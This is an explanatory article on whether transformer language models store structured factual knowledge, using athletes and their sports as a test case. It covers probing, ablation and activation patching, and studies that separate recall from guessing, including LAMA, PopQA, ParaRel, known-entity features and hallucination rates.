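# Whether transformer language models store structured world knowledge: the case of athletes and their sports

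## Why grammar does not choose "basketball", and how a transformer completes the sentence

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and it can produce an answer, an essay or a piece of code by adding one word at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network whose basic layout has hardly changed since 2018. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to the words that actually follow. They do not type in facts, yet trained models correctly complete many sentences about people, places and dates. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to find out where that ability comes from and what form the information behind it takes.

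Athletes and their sports make a handy test case because there are thousands of such facts, most have one right answer, and in English the answer is often a single common word. To complete "Shaquille O'Neal plays" correctly, a model must rank "basketball" above "baseball". Grammar alone doesn't determine this ranking, since both words are grammatical there.

### What grammar settles and what it leaves open

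Linguists isolate a grammatical rule with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word, of which speakers accept only one. Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, use the pair "the boy eats" and "the boy eat", with an asterisk in front of the bad form. The same device works on O'Neal:

- Shaquille O'Neal plays basketball.
- \*Shaquille O'Neal play basketball.
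- Shaquille O'Neal plays baseball.
- Shaquille O'Neal plays chess.

The second sentence is ungrammatical regardless of who O'Neal is. The third and fourth are grammatical but false as statements of his profession. Someone who knew English well but had never heard of O'Neal could correct the second sentence but would have no grounds for objecting to the third.

Beyond verb agreement, English also restricts which words can follow "play". People play games, instruments and roles, but they do not "play swimming" or "play boxing", although both are sports. This restriction comes from the verb and holds for every subject. Grammar, if defined broadly enough to include which words go together, therefore cuts a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words to a much shorter list, which still includes "basketball", "baseball", "chess" and "drums".

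Language models are good at the part that grammar does settle. Chang and Bergen report that they generally prefer "plays" to "play" in "The girl who had three dogs plays accordion", where the plural "dogs" would mislead a system that looked only at neighbouring words. But a model's overall success at predicting text doesn't show how well it handles grammar. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) pointed out that the usual score mixes grammar with common word pairings, meaning and context, and mostly rewards the pairings and meaning because most sentences are grammatically simple. This mixture also complicates the study of facts, and the O'Neal prompt avoids the problem by keeping the grammar fixed while the name changes.

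Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. English grammar, even broadly understood, allows "basketball", "baseball", "soccer" and "chess" after "Shaquille O'Neal plays".
2. It allows the same words after any other athlete's name. Replacing O'Neal with Megan Rapinoe, the American soccer player, changes nothing in the grammar of the sentence.
3. A model ranks the correct sport first for many athletes across several sports, on prompts that differ only in the name.
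4. Neither the prompt nor the spelling of the name states the sport.
5. So the model draws on information that links particular names to particular sports. Since neither grammar nor the prompt supplies that information, the model itself must carry it.

The third premise is empirical, and a single correct answer doesn't support it, because a model that answered "basketball" for everybody would also be right about O'Neal. The fourth premise is slightly too strong. A name can hint at a nationality, which can hint at a sport, so a careful test has to account for guessing.

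Suppose there are 300 athletes, each equally likely to play any of three sports, with no relation between name and sport. A predictor using only grammar would get about 100 right. A predictor that got all 300 right would have to single out the true assignment from 3^300 possible ones. That takes 300 × log₂ 3, or about 475 bits of information, none of which comes from grammar. This is only about 60 bytes, less than a text message.

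The argument doesn't show how the model carries those bits. Even an n-gram model, a table that records how often each word has followed the preceding few words, could satisfy it. If "O'Neal plays" was followed by "basketball" forty times in the training text and by "baseball" once, the table gives the right answer, though it holds information about O'Neal only in a very thin sense. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary view on which language models are just this at an enormous scale. They compare it with "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it holds a huge table of inputs and replies. They reject the view because of what researchers have found inside models, and argue that a model can output "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because it has internally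 linked a representation of Jordan to one of basketball players. That may well be right, but showing it takes evidence from inside the model, because the grammar argument alone can't distinguish a link between two concepts from a row in a table.

### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

The contrast between "\*play basketball" and "plays baseball" illustrates a distinction that *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) put at the centre of the debate. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and statistical regularities, which govern what strings could be words, how words take endings and how they combine into sentences. Functional linguistic competence is the use of language in the world, which requires abilities that are not specific to language. The paper lists four: formal reasoning, world knowledge,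 keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and social reasoning. O'Neal's sport falls under world knowledge, the information about people, things and events that the rules of a language do not supply. A person could learn his sport by watching him play with the sound off.

Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal competence, so the oddness of "plays swimming" is a formal matter. They count general conceptual knowledge as functional competence, and recognizing that "O'Neal plays baseball" is false depends on that knowledge.

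They base this distinction on evidence from the human brain. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still play chess, do arithmetic and use what they know about the world. People with semantic dementia show roughly the reverse pattern. They can still speak but fail tasks that depend on knowing, for example, that pumpkins are typically orange, even when tested with pictures. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on what it means to credit such systems with understanding, remarks that one can find the distinction useful without accepting the neuroscience.

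Translating the sentence shows the difference. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) notes that formal competence varies from one language to the next, while a bilingual speaker uses the same functional skills in both. In French the sentence becomes "Shaquille O'Neal joue au basket", which changes the verb ending and adds "au" before the noun but keeps the same sport.

Formal and functional competence can also develop at different rates in language models. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested the rare English construction "let alone" on models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up. The models learned where the phrase can appear in a sentence but not what it means. Large models do much better on world knowledge than these small ones. Mahowald and colleagues, writing about systems up to GPT-4, still called functional competence patchy, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's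 *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) described it as improving fast. Their example of formal competence is continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and their example of functional competence is continuing "France, whose capital," with "Paris".

A serious objection is that a language model learns grammar and facts from the same source, the patterns in which words occur, and the training text doesn't mark which patterns are grammatical rules and which are facts. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea that such patterns carry meaning to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who held in the 1950s that words in similar surroundings have related meanings. Word2Vec, a 2013 program that turned words into lists of numbers by predicting their neighbours, picked up both grammar and meaning from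 this one task. The step from "walk" to "walked" was parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", and the step from "man" to "woman" led from "king" to "queen". On this view, such a system connects "O'Neal" with "basketball" in the same way that it connects "keys" with "are". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) takes this objection furthest. It argues that if the same editing methods change facts and verb forms equally well, then putting the Space Needle in Seattle would be no different for the model from writing "the apple is red" instead of "the apple are red", and there may be no dividing line between the mechanisms.

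The objection has force against anyone who infers that a model must separate the two kinds of information because linguists do. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The objection has much less force against the argument from grammar to fact, which depends only on what the information is about. If O'Neal had taken up baseball as a boy, the rules of English would be the same, but "basketball" would be the wrong word. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish connections that belong to a concept, such as that between "cat" and "mammal", from connections that depend on how the world happens to be, such as that between Marie Curie and physics. They concede that philosophers dispute how sharp this distinction is, and some cases are hard to classify, though O'Neal's career is clearly not one of them. For example, Hanna and colleagues treat completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower"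 as a test of word meaning, and hence as formal, but a botanist might call it a fact about roses.

Grammar and world knowledge differ in content even if they are processed together. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* summarises a 2004 study by Hagoort and colleagues, in which volunteers read that Dutch trains are yellow (true), white (false) or sour (nonsensical). Compared with the true sentence, both of the others produced a larger N400, a brain wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, and more activity in the same part of the left frontal cortex. Readers seemed to detect falsehood as fast as nonsense. *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds* (Martin, Garcia and colleagues, 2014) did find a difference in timing. The response to nonsensical words differed from the response to correct ones at an earlier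 stage, while the response to false words differed by the time of the N400. The human evidence on timing is therefore mixed, but neither result implies that the colour of Dutch trains is a rule of the Dutch language.

In practice, it is still hard to separate a model's conceptual knowledge from its knowledge of which words appear together. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a set of tests for basic knowledge of the physical and social world, attributes much of the difficulty of testing to this problem. It notes that such basic knowledge is not specific to language, since infants have some of it before they can speak, but that text still contains a great deal of it. The problem is acute for O'Neal because "O'Neal" and "basketball" appear together so often.

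### How a transformer produces the next word

Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of, typically, 30,000 to 250,000 entries. Chang and Bergen show "preposterous!" split into "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". A common first name may be a single token, while "Shaquille" may well need several. The model then has no single entry for "Shaquille O'Neal" and has to represent him by combining tokens, some of which also appear in other people's names.

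Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model looks up in a table. At this point the vector for "Neal" is the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position. It now passes through a stack of layers, usually between ten and a hundred, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is its residual stream. In outline, each layer performs two additions at every position:

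x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Each layer adds to x instead of replacing it, so information that enters early can survive to the end, and a later layer can use what an earlier one added.

The attention step is the only one that moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. At the current position, each head computes a query vector, which describes the information to fetch. At every position it can draw on, the head computes a key, which describes the information there, and a value, which is the information it can pass on. The head scores each key by multiplying it with the query entry by entry and adding up the products. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted values to the residual stream at the current position. At "plays", for instance, a head whose query matched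 the keys of personal names would add information from the position of "Neal".

In models that generate text, attention heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones. The position of "Neal" can receive information from "Shaquille" but not from "plays". So anything the model computes about O'Neal at his name cannot depend on the later words that show the sentence is about a sport.

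The other addition comes from the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which handles one position at a time. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of explanations for a general audience, uses "Michael Jordan plays basketball" as its worked example for this component and stresses that the vectors exchange nothing with each other during the step. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one grid of numbers to get a longer list, whose entries are the layer's neurons. It then applies a function that lets strong positive values through and largely suppresses the rest, and multiplies by a second grid to return to the original length. Written compactly, with B and C for the two grids and f for the filtering function:

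MLP(x) = C · f(B · x)

Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised case in which one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and a single large number in the second grid connects it to "in San Francisco". The equivalent for O'Neal would be a neuron that responds to him and a strong connection from it to "basketball". They add that real models are rarely this simple. A model usually represents a property as a direction in the vector space, which is a pattern across many entries, and researchers call such a property a feature.

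After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by yet another grid to get one raw score, or logit, for every token on its list. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the score of token w, then

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v on the list.

The probabilities in the following table are invented. They show the kind of output to expect from a model that matches both athletes to the correct sports.

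| Next word | Possible in English? | After "Shaquille O'Neal plays" | After "Megan Rapinoe plays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | yes | 60% | 1% |
| soccer | yes | 1% | 58% |
| baseball | yes | 1% | 1% |
| chess | yes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| for | yes | 14% | 15% |
| the | yes | 12% | 12% |
| than | no | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| all other words | | 11.5% | 12.5% |

The row for "than" reflects grammar and is the same in both columns. Nearly all the difference between the columns is in the rows for basketball and soccer. In the O'Neal column, "basketball" is sixty times as probable as "baseball", a gap of about 4.1 between their logits, since exp(4.1) is roughly 60. In the Rapinoe column, the gap is zero. Much of the remaining probability goes to words such as "for", which fit the sentence but don't identify the sport. Experimenters therefore often compare only the candidate sports, or phrase the prompt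 so that a sport has to come next.

All the grids in this account, and the table that turns tokens into vectors, consist of weights, which are numbers set during training. Small models have about a hundred million weights and large ones have hundreds of billions. Beckmann and Queloz estimate that more than two thirds of them are in the MLP layers. During training, gradient descent compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A transformer without a search engine or a database has only the prompt and the weights to compute from. The prompt does not mention basketball, so the connection between the athlete and the sport must be in the weights. No weight is labelled with what it represents, and a single fact may depend on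 a great many of them.

### Ways of looking inside

Three methods supply most of the evidence about where and how a model holds a fact.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the sport from a weighted sum of the entries in one of the model's internal vectors, such as the one at the last token of an athlete's name. If the probe succeeds on athletes it wasn't trained on, the vector contains information about the athlete's sport, though the model may not use it.

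Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, often by setting its output to zero or its average value, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Hanna and colleagues caution that zeroing can put the rest of the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage rather than a missing fact.

Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, for example one about O'Neal and one about Rapinoe, and copies an internal vector from the second run into the first. If the first run's prediction then changes from "basketball" to "soccer", that vector helps cause the model's choice between the two sports, at least for those two prompts.

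### What would make the knowledge structured

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). To test a model on this fact, the researchers turned the subject and relation into a prompt and checked whether the model's continuation matched the object. The O'Neal fact would be (Shaquille O'Neal, plays sport, basketball).

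The three-part notation is the researchers' own, and a correct answer does not show that anything inside the model has three parts, since a table of word sequences could also produce the answer. A triple has separate parts that can be recombined, so the same man can appear with other relations and the same relation with other people. Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it, and propose two signs of knowing. The knowledge should generalise to other wordings and contexts, and it should be specific, so that changing one fact leaves others alone. Five tests, including these two, give the word "structured" a definite meaning.

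1. Stability under rewording. "O'Neal plays", "The sport O'Neal is famous for is" and "O'Neal made his living on the court in" should all lead to the same sport. An n-gram table has to meet each wording separately. Mahowald and colleagues listed inconsistency of this kind among the main weaknesses of the models they reviewed.

2. Specificity to the person. The information should attach to Shaquille O'Neal, and neither to everyone with the surname O'Neal nor to tall American athletes in general. Meng and colleagues apply the same standard to a false fact that they inserted: a model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should not move other tourist attractions there as well.

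3. Separability by attribute. A model that has his sport, his height and his former teams should hold them in such a way that one can be read, or changed, without disturbing the rest. In their account of the Golden Gate Bridge, Beckmann and Queloz imagine an MLP layer whose output is a sum of distinct directions, one for the city, one for the year of completion and one for the designer. Whether real models come close to that picture is a matter for probing and patching.

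4. Use in inference. From the fact that O'Neal plays basketball it follows that his sport uses a hoop and that a team has five players on court, and a model should be able to get from his name to the hoop even if no text ever put the two side by side. Meng and colleagues tried something similar on their edited model. Asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it gave directions to Rome.

5. Availability in both directions. A person who learns that Paris is the capital of France can answer either "What is the capital of France?" or "Which country has Paris as its capital?", and Hanna and colleagues include both forms among their tasks. Sports need more care. "Basketball is played by" has thousands of correct continuations, so a model that fails to offer O'Neal has not made a mistake. A fair reverse test starts from a description that fits only one person, such as the centre who won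 three consecutive championships with the Los Angeles Lakers from 2000 to 2002, and asks for the name.

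## Telling recall from guessing

A model that completes "Shaquille O'Neal plays" with "basketball" may have stored the fact. It may also have guessed the sport from the look of the name, or chosen the sport that most often follows such a prompt. All three methods can produce the right answer for O'Neal, so researchers need evidence that the model stored the fact before they ask whether the stored fact has structure.

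Guessing can account for much of a good score. Suppose a model knows the sport of a fraction k of the athletes on a test and guesses for the rest, and that each guess is right with probability g. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k) · g, which gives k = (A − g) / (1 − g).

With three equally common sports, the chance g of guessing correctly is one third, and an accuracy of 80% means that the model recalls the sport for 70% of the athletes. If 70% of the athletes play soccer, a model that answers "soccer" whenever it can't recall the sport can also score 80%, while recalling it for only a third of the athletes. Estimating g is hard because it depends on what the model can infer from the name and the wording of the prompt.

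### The fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential attempt to measure what language models know, counted a model as knowing a fact if it put the right word in a gap, as in "Dante was born in ___". This definition took no account of guessing. The paper's test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), took facts from existing collections. The largest part came from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and held 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's native language or a footballer's position. The researchers wrote one sentence template for each relation and kept only facts whose answer was a single token. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The main score was the share of facts for which the right word came first, averaged over the relations.

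The best model was BERT-large, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It has 340 million weights and predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. It scored 32.3% on the Wikidata facts, close to the 33.8% scored by a conventional program that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them. Petroni and colleagues also calculated the highest score a model could get by always giving the same answer for a given relation.

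| Kind of relation | Always the commonest answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as "capital of" | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| All 41 relations | 22.0% | 32.3% |

An athlete's main sport is a many-to-one relation, since thousands of players share one sport. On relations of this kind, BERT-large beat always giving the most common answer by only ten percentage points. The formula then gives a k of about 14%, compared with 74% for one-to-one relations. This estimate is rough, because BERT knew more than 14% if its guesses were worse than the most common answer, and less if it could guess better from names.

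Other details also point to guessing. BERT did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did, as one would expect of a model that favors common answers. Two of the published examples concern footballers. For the position of Patrick Oboya, a midfielder, BERT-large ranked "centre" and "center" above "midfielder". For Dani Alves, a Brazilian who then counted as a Barcelona player, its top five answers were all wrong but suited a Portuguese-sounding name: Santos, Porto, Sporting, Brazil and Portugal. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without having "understood" the sentences that state the facts.

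### What a name gives away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed that BERT could base an answer on a person's name alone. The smaller version of BERT predicted "French" as the native language of Jean Marais, a French actor. But for the French-speaking actors Daniel Ceccaldi, Sylvia Lopez and Orane Demazis, it predicted "Italian", "Spanish" and "Albanian". Someone who saw only the answer about Marais would have concluded that the model had stored his native language.

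To test what BERT could answer without clues from names, the researchers removed the guessable questions from LAMA. The first filter deleted every question whose answer appeared in the name it asked about, such as who makes the Apple Watch, which removed 12% of the questions. For the second filter, they gave BERT each part of a person's name separately, in a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three predictions, they deleted that question. This filter removed more than half the questions about nationality and native language.

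On the facts Poerner and colleagues used, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after the second, so about three quarters of it remained. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. They also built a version of the smaller model that had no access to the spelling of the name. It received a single vector for the person or thing instead, computed from Wikipedia's text and links. This version started at almost the same score, 29.1%, and lost less than one point. BERT therefore did worse on the filtered questions because it had been relying on the spelling, not simply because those questions were harder.

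The remaining 23% is an imperfect measure of recall. The filters deleted some questions that BERT might have answered from memory as well as from the name, since an actor with a typical French name can also be famous. They also left in questions that a model could get right by giving the most common answer. The second filter covered only places, nationalities and languages, so a model could still infer an athlete's nationality from their name and then choose a sport that is popular in that country.

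Testing a model on invented people is a stricter control, because it can't have memorised anything about them. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) filled sentence templates with names from a name generator and found thousands of predictions that stayed the same when the templates were reworded. These predictions must come either from a rule of thumb, such as that a person called Kye Ji-Su is probably South Korean, or from the prompt, as when a model completes "was born in" with "London" whatever the name.

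Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as recall only if it was correct and stable, had no such cue behind it, and concerned a subject with enough Wikipedia readers that the model had probably learned the fact. These criteria left 191 facts for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, and 601 for Llama 2 13B, from 2023. The thresholds were deliberately strict and the tests covered only seven relations, so these counts don't estimate how much each model knows.

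Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 prompts that other researchers had used to find out where GPT-2 XL stores its facts. The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built, and the model completes all of them correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 could be answered using rules of thumb, and that 365 concerned subjects probably too obscure for the model to have memorised. Recall and guessing looked different inside the models. When the model recalled a fact, MLP layers in the middle of the network contributed heavily at the position of the name. When it guessed, late MLP layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. An average over both kinds of answer describes neither very well. Choosing only prompts that a model gets right doesn't separate the two, and Google DeepMind's 2023 study of athletes' sports also selected athletes in that way.

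### How often the person appears in text

If a model recalls facts from its training text, it should be more accurate about athletes who appear there more often. There is no such reason to expect higher accuracy on famous athletes if the model is guessing from the spelling of their names.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, including "What sport does X play?". They measured a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose with popularity in nearly every relation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 on the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller open model, scored 16% on those 4,000. The larger models were better mainly on the popular subjects.

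Sport was among the relations where popularity was only weakly linked to accuracy, and accuracy on it tended to be high. Mallen and colleagues took this as a sign that models were using surface clues. There are few common sports, so guessing a dominant one is often correct, just as "red" is often correct for the colour of something. Another explanation is that a text about even an obscure athlete nearly always mentions the sport, while a text about an obscure film may not name its director. A model might then learn the sports of little-known players from very few pages. The popularity scores don't show which explanation is right, which is a problem for using athletes as the test case.

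Page views are also only a stand-in for training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) directly counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a general quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. When the subject and the answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. For O'Neal, then, the important pages would be those that mention both him and basketball.

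Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every training document that linked subject and answer, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights from scratch on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full data on questions that had originally had many documents, and both models did badly on questions that had had few.

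A model that worked only from how names look should have lost little, because it could still have learned from other people's names which spellings go with which languages or places. The result therefore supports recall. The test was a little imprecise, since the deletions removed about 30% of the training data and only some of the deleted documents stated the fact. In a sample of 300, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, if many of the deleted documents were irrelevant, the drop is harder to explain without recall.

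### Whether the answer survives rewording

A model that has reliably stored O'Neal's sport should name it whether the prompt says "plays" or "is a professional player of". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* with ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead to the same television channel. They had each model choose among the possible answers for the relation, and scored consistency on the relations with one right answer per subject.

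Their measure of consistency is the share of pairs of wordings on which the model gives the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If three prompts about O'Neal produce "basketball", "basketball" and "football", two of the three answers are right but only one of the three pairs agrees, so consistency is 33%.

| | Right on the standard wording | Pairs of wordings that agree | Right on every wording |
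|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |

On the strictest measure, BERT-large's lead over the constant answer shrank from 25 points to about six. The model was more consistent where it had shown some knowledge, with 65% of pairs agreeing when at least one wording produced the right answer, compared with 48% when none did.

Consistency alone can't establish recall, as the first row of the table shows. A model that answers "soccer" for everybody is consistent, and so is one that always guesses the sport from the spelling of the name. Elazar and colleagues counted answers as consistent even if they were false. Rewording the prompt exposes answers that depend on a particular phrase, but other controls are needed to rule out guesses based on the name or the most common answer.

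These figures are for models from 2018 and 2019. In a survey of work up to 2023, Chang and Bergen still found that slight changes in phrasing could lead models to make false statements. Training on varied wordings makes facts easier to retrieve, so BERT's scores should not be used to estimate how well current models do.

### Four names compared

The entries below use four kinds of name to show what the controls add. They are predictions, not results, and they assume that soccer is the most common sport on the test and that a model follows only one strategy throughout.

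| Name | Recall of a stored fact | Guess from the look of the name | Commonest sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaquille O'Neal, famous | basketball, under every wording | an American sport, perhaps basketball | soccer |
| Jonas Pierre, obscure | basketball if the model learned it, otherwise no firm answer | a sport popular in French-speaking countries, perhaps soccer | soccer |
| Wilson Brown, invented | no firm answer, or a refusal | a sport that suits an English name, under every wording | soccer |
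| Anthony Davis, shared by two athletes | basketball or American football, depending on which man the context identifies | the same sport for both men | soccer |

O'Neal is the weakest test of the four, because a model could also guess basketball from an American-looking name. Jonas Pierre, an American who played professional basketball in Canada, is a more useful test because neither his name nor the most common sport would lead a model to guess basketball. Answering "basketball" for him under several wordings is good evidence of recall, while failing to do so shows only that the model doesn't know this player.

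An invented name such as Wilson Brown shows how the model answers when it has nothing to recall. Its answers for a long list of invented names, built from the same kinds of first name and surname as the real ones, give an estimate of g. If a model answers "basketball" for 40% of invented American names, then the same answer for an obscure real American is weak evidence of recall.

Athletes who share a name can help show whether a model has stored facts about a person or only associates a name with a sport. One Anthony Davis is a basketball star who went to the University of Kentucky, and another played American football and went to Rutgers. If a model's answer changes from basketball to football when the prompt is "Anthony Davis, who went to Rutgers, plays", neither the name itself nor a guess at the most common sport can explain the change. An experimenter would also have to try "Wilson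 Brown, who went to Rutgers, plays", in case the university alone suggests football.

PopQA contains real mix-ups of this kind. GPT-3 correctly described Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter, but called him a mathematician when the prompt included a retrieved Wikipedia passage about a mathematician of the same name. GPT-3 was also asked which country Pierre is in, meaning the capital of South Dakota. It first answered France, which looks like a guess from the name. After the search program supplied a passage about the basketball player Jonas Pierre, GPT-3 changed its answer to the United States. That counted as correct, although the passage was not about the city.

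### Signals for known and unknown names

All of these controls infer recall from a model's answers. A more direct approach is to compare the model's internal vectors for names it has learned about and names it has not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a difference between the two in the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and reproduced the findings in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

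They used real basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the names in between. They then looked at the residual stream at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

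x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is its strength in the vector, and b is a constant. For any one vector, nearly all the strengths are zero. For each direction, the researchers took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. They looked for directions that separated known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs alike.

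The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "Wilson Brown", the invented player. The misspelling is informative because "Joordan" looks almost exactly like "Jordan" and would support nearly the same guess about nationality or sport. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name direction was active more often on these. They acknowledge that their method of labelling names is imperfect, because a model can correctly guess some attributes of an unfamiliar player.

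A direction that merely correlates with familiarity might have no effect on the answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore changed its strength, by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at the name and at the tokens that close the question:

x ← x + α · d

They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the known-name direction. When they added the unknown-name direction, it declined to answer about a well-known basketball player whom it had the information to describe. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known-name direction lowered them only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers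 altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream in those layers, so the effects might have come from general disruption. To check this, the researchers also added random directions from the same dictionary at the same strength. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-weight model. The researchers still traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads normally copy attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name. Familiarity with a name seems to help control whether the model uses the information stored at that name's position.

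Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a group of features, active without any special trigger, leads it to state that it lacks the information. When the question concerns Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers become active and suppress this default, and the model answers "basketball". For "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines.

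The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features, or suppressed those for "unknown name" or "can't answer", while the model was processing the question about Batkin. The model now produced, quite consistently, the answer that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The intervention removed the refusal without supplying a fact, so the model's answer was a guess, though one of the right type, an activity that a person can play. For Jordan, the researchers had found two routes to "basketball". One depended on features specific to him, and the other was a general tendency to name a sport, triggered by the word "sport" in the question. Only the general tendency was available for Batkin. It is unclear why the model produced "chess". The name may resemble those of some Russian chess masters, but that is speculation.

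Anthropic reports that the same failure can happen without any intervention. If a name is familiar to the model but the model has no other information about the person, the known-name features can still suppress the refusal, and the model produces a made-up answer. These features therefore track familiarity with a name, which doesn't guarantee that the model has stored a particular fact about the person. For example, a model may have been trained on hundreds of lists containing an athlete's name without learning the athlete's sport. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

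Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of whether an individual answer was right. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a direction that was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still unknown. Its strength just before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 73, where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100. They left basketball players out of this test because the model declined nearly every question about them.

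### How often models guess when they lack a fact

Because chat models can decline, testers can count how often they answer anyway when they lack a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that covers factual knowledge in several domains. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

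When the test appeared in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had the best accuracy, 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Out of every 100 questions, each model failed to answer 61 correctly. Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to about 39 of these and GPT-5 to about 49, and they declined to answer the rest.

The test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, penalises wrong answers of this kind. Only three leading models scored above zero on it at launch.

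A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, while one that answered 95% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%. *AA-Omniscience* therefore treats knowledge and reliability as separate qualities, and lists Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with less knowledge but more reliability.

The rate also differs from how often the model guesses. Some wrong answers come from facts the model learned incorrectly, and lucky guesses count as correct, so they drop out of the calculation. Lucky guesses have little effect when a question has thousands of possible answers, but a large effect for sports. Suppose a model doesn't know the sport of 60 athletes, guesses for 30 of them and declines for the other 30. If ten of the guesses are right, its rate on these athletes is 20 out of 50, or 40%,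 although it guessed half the time.

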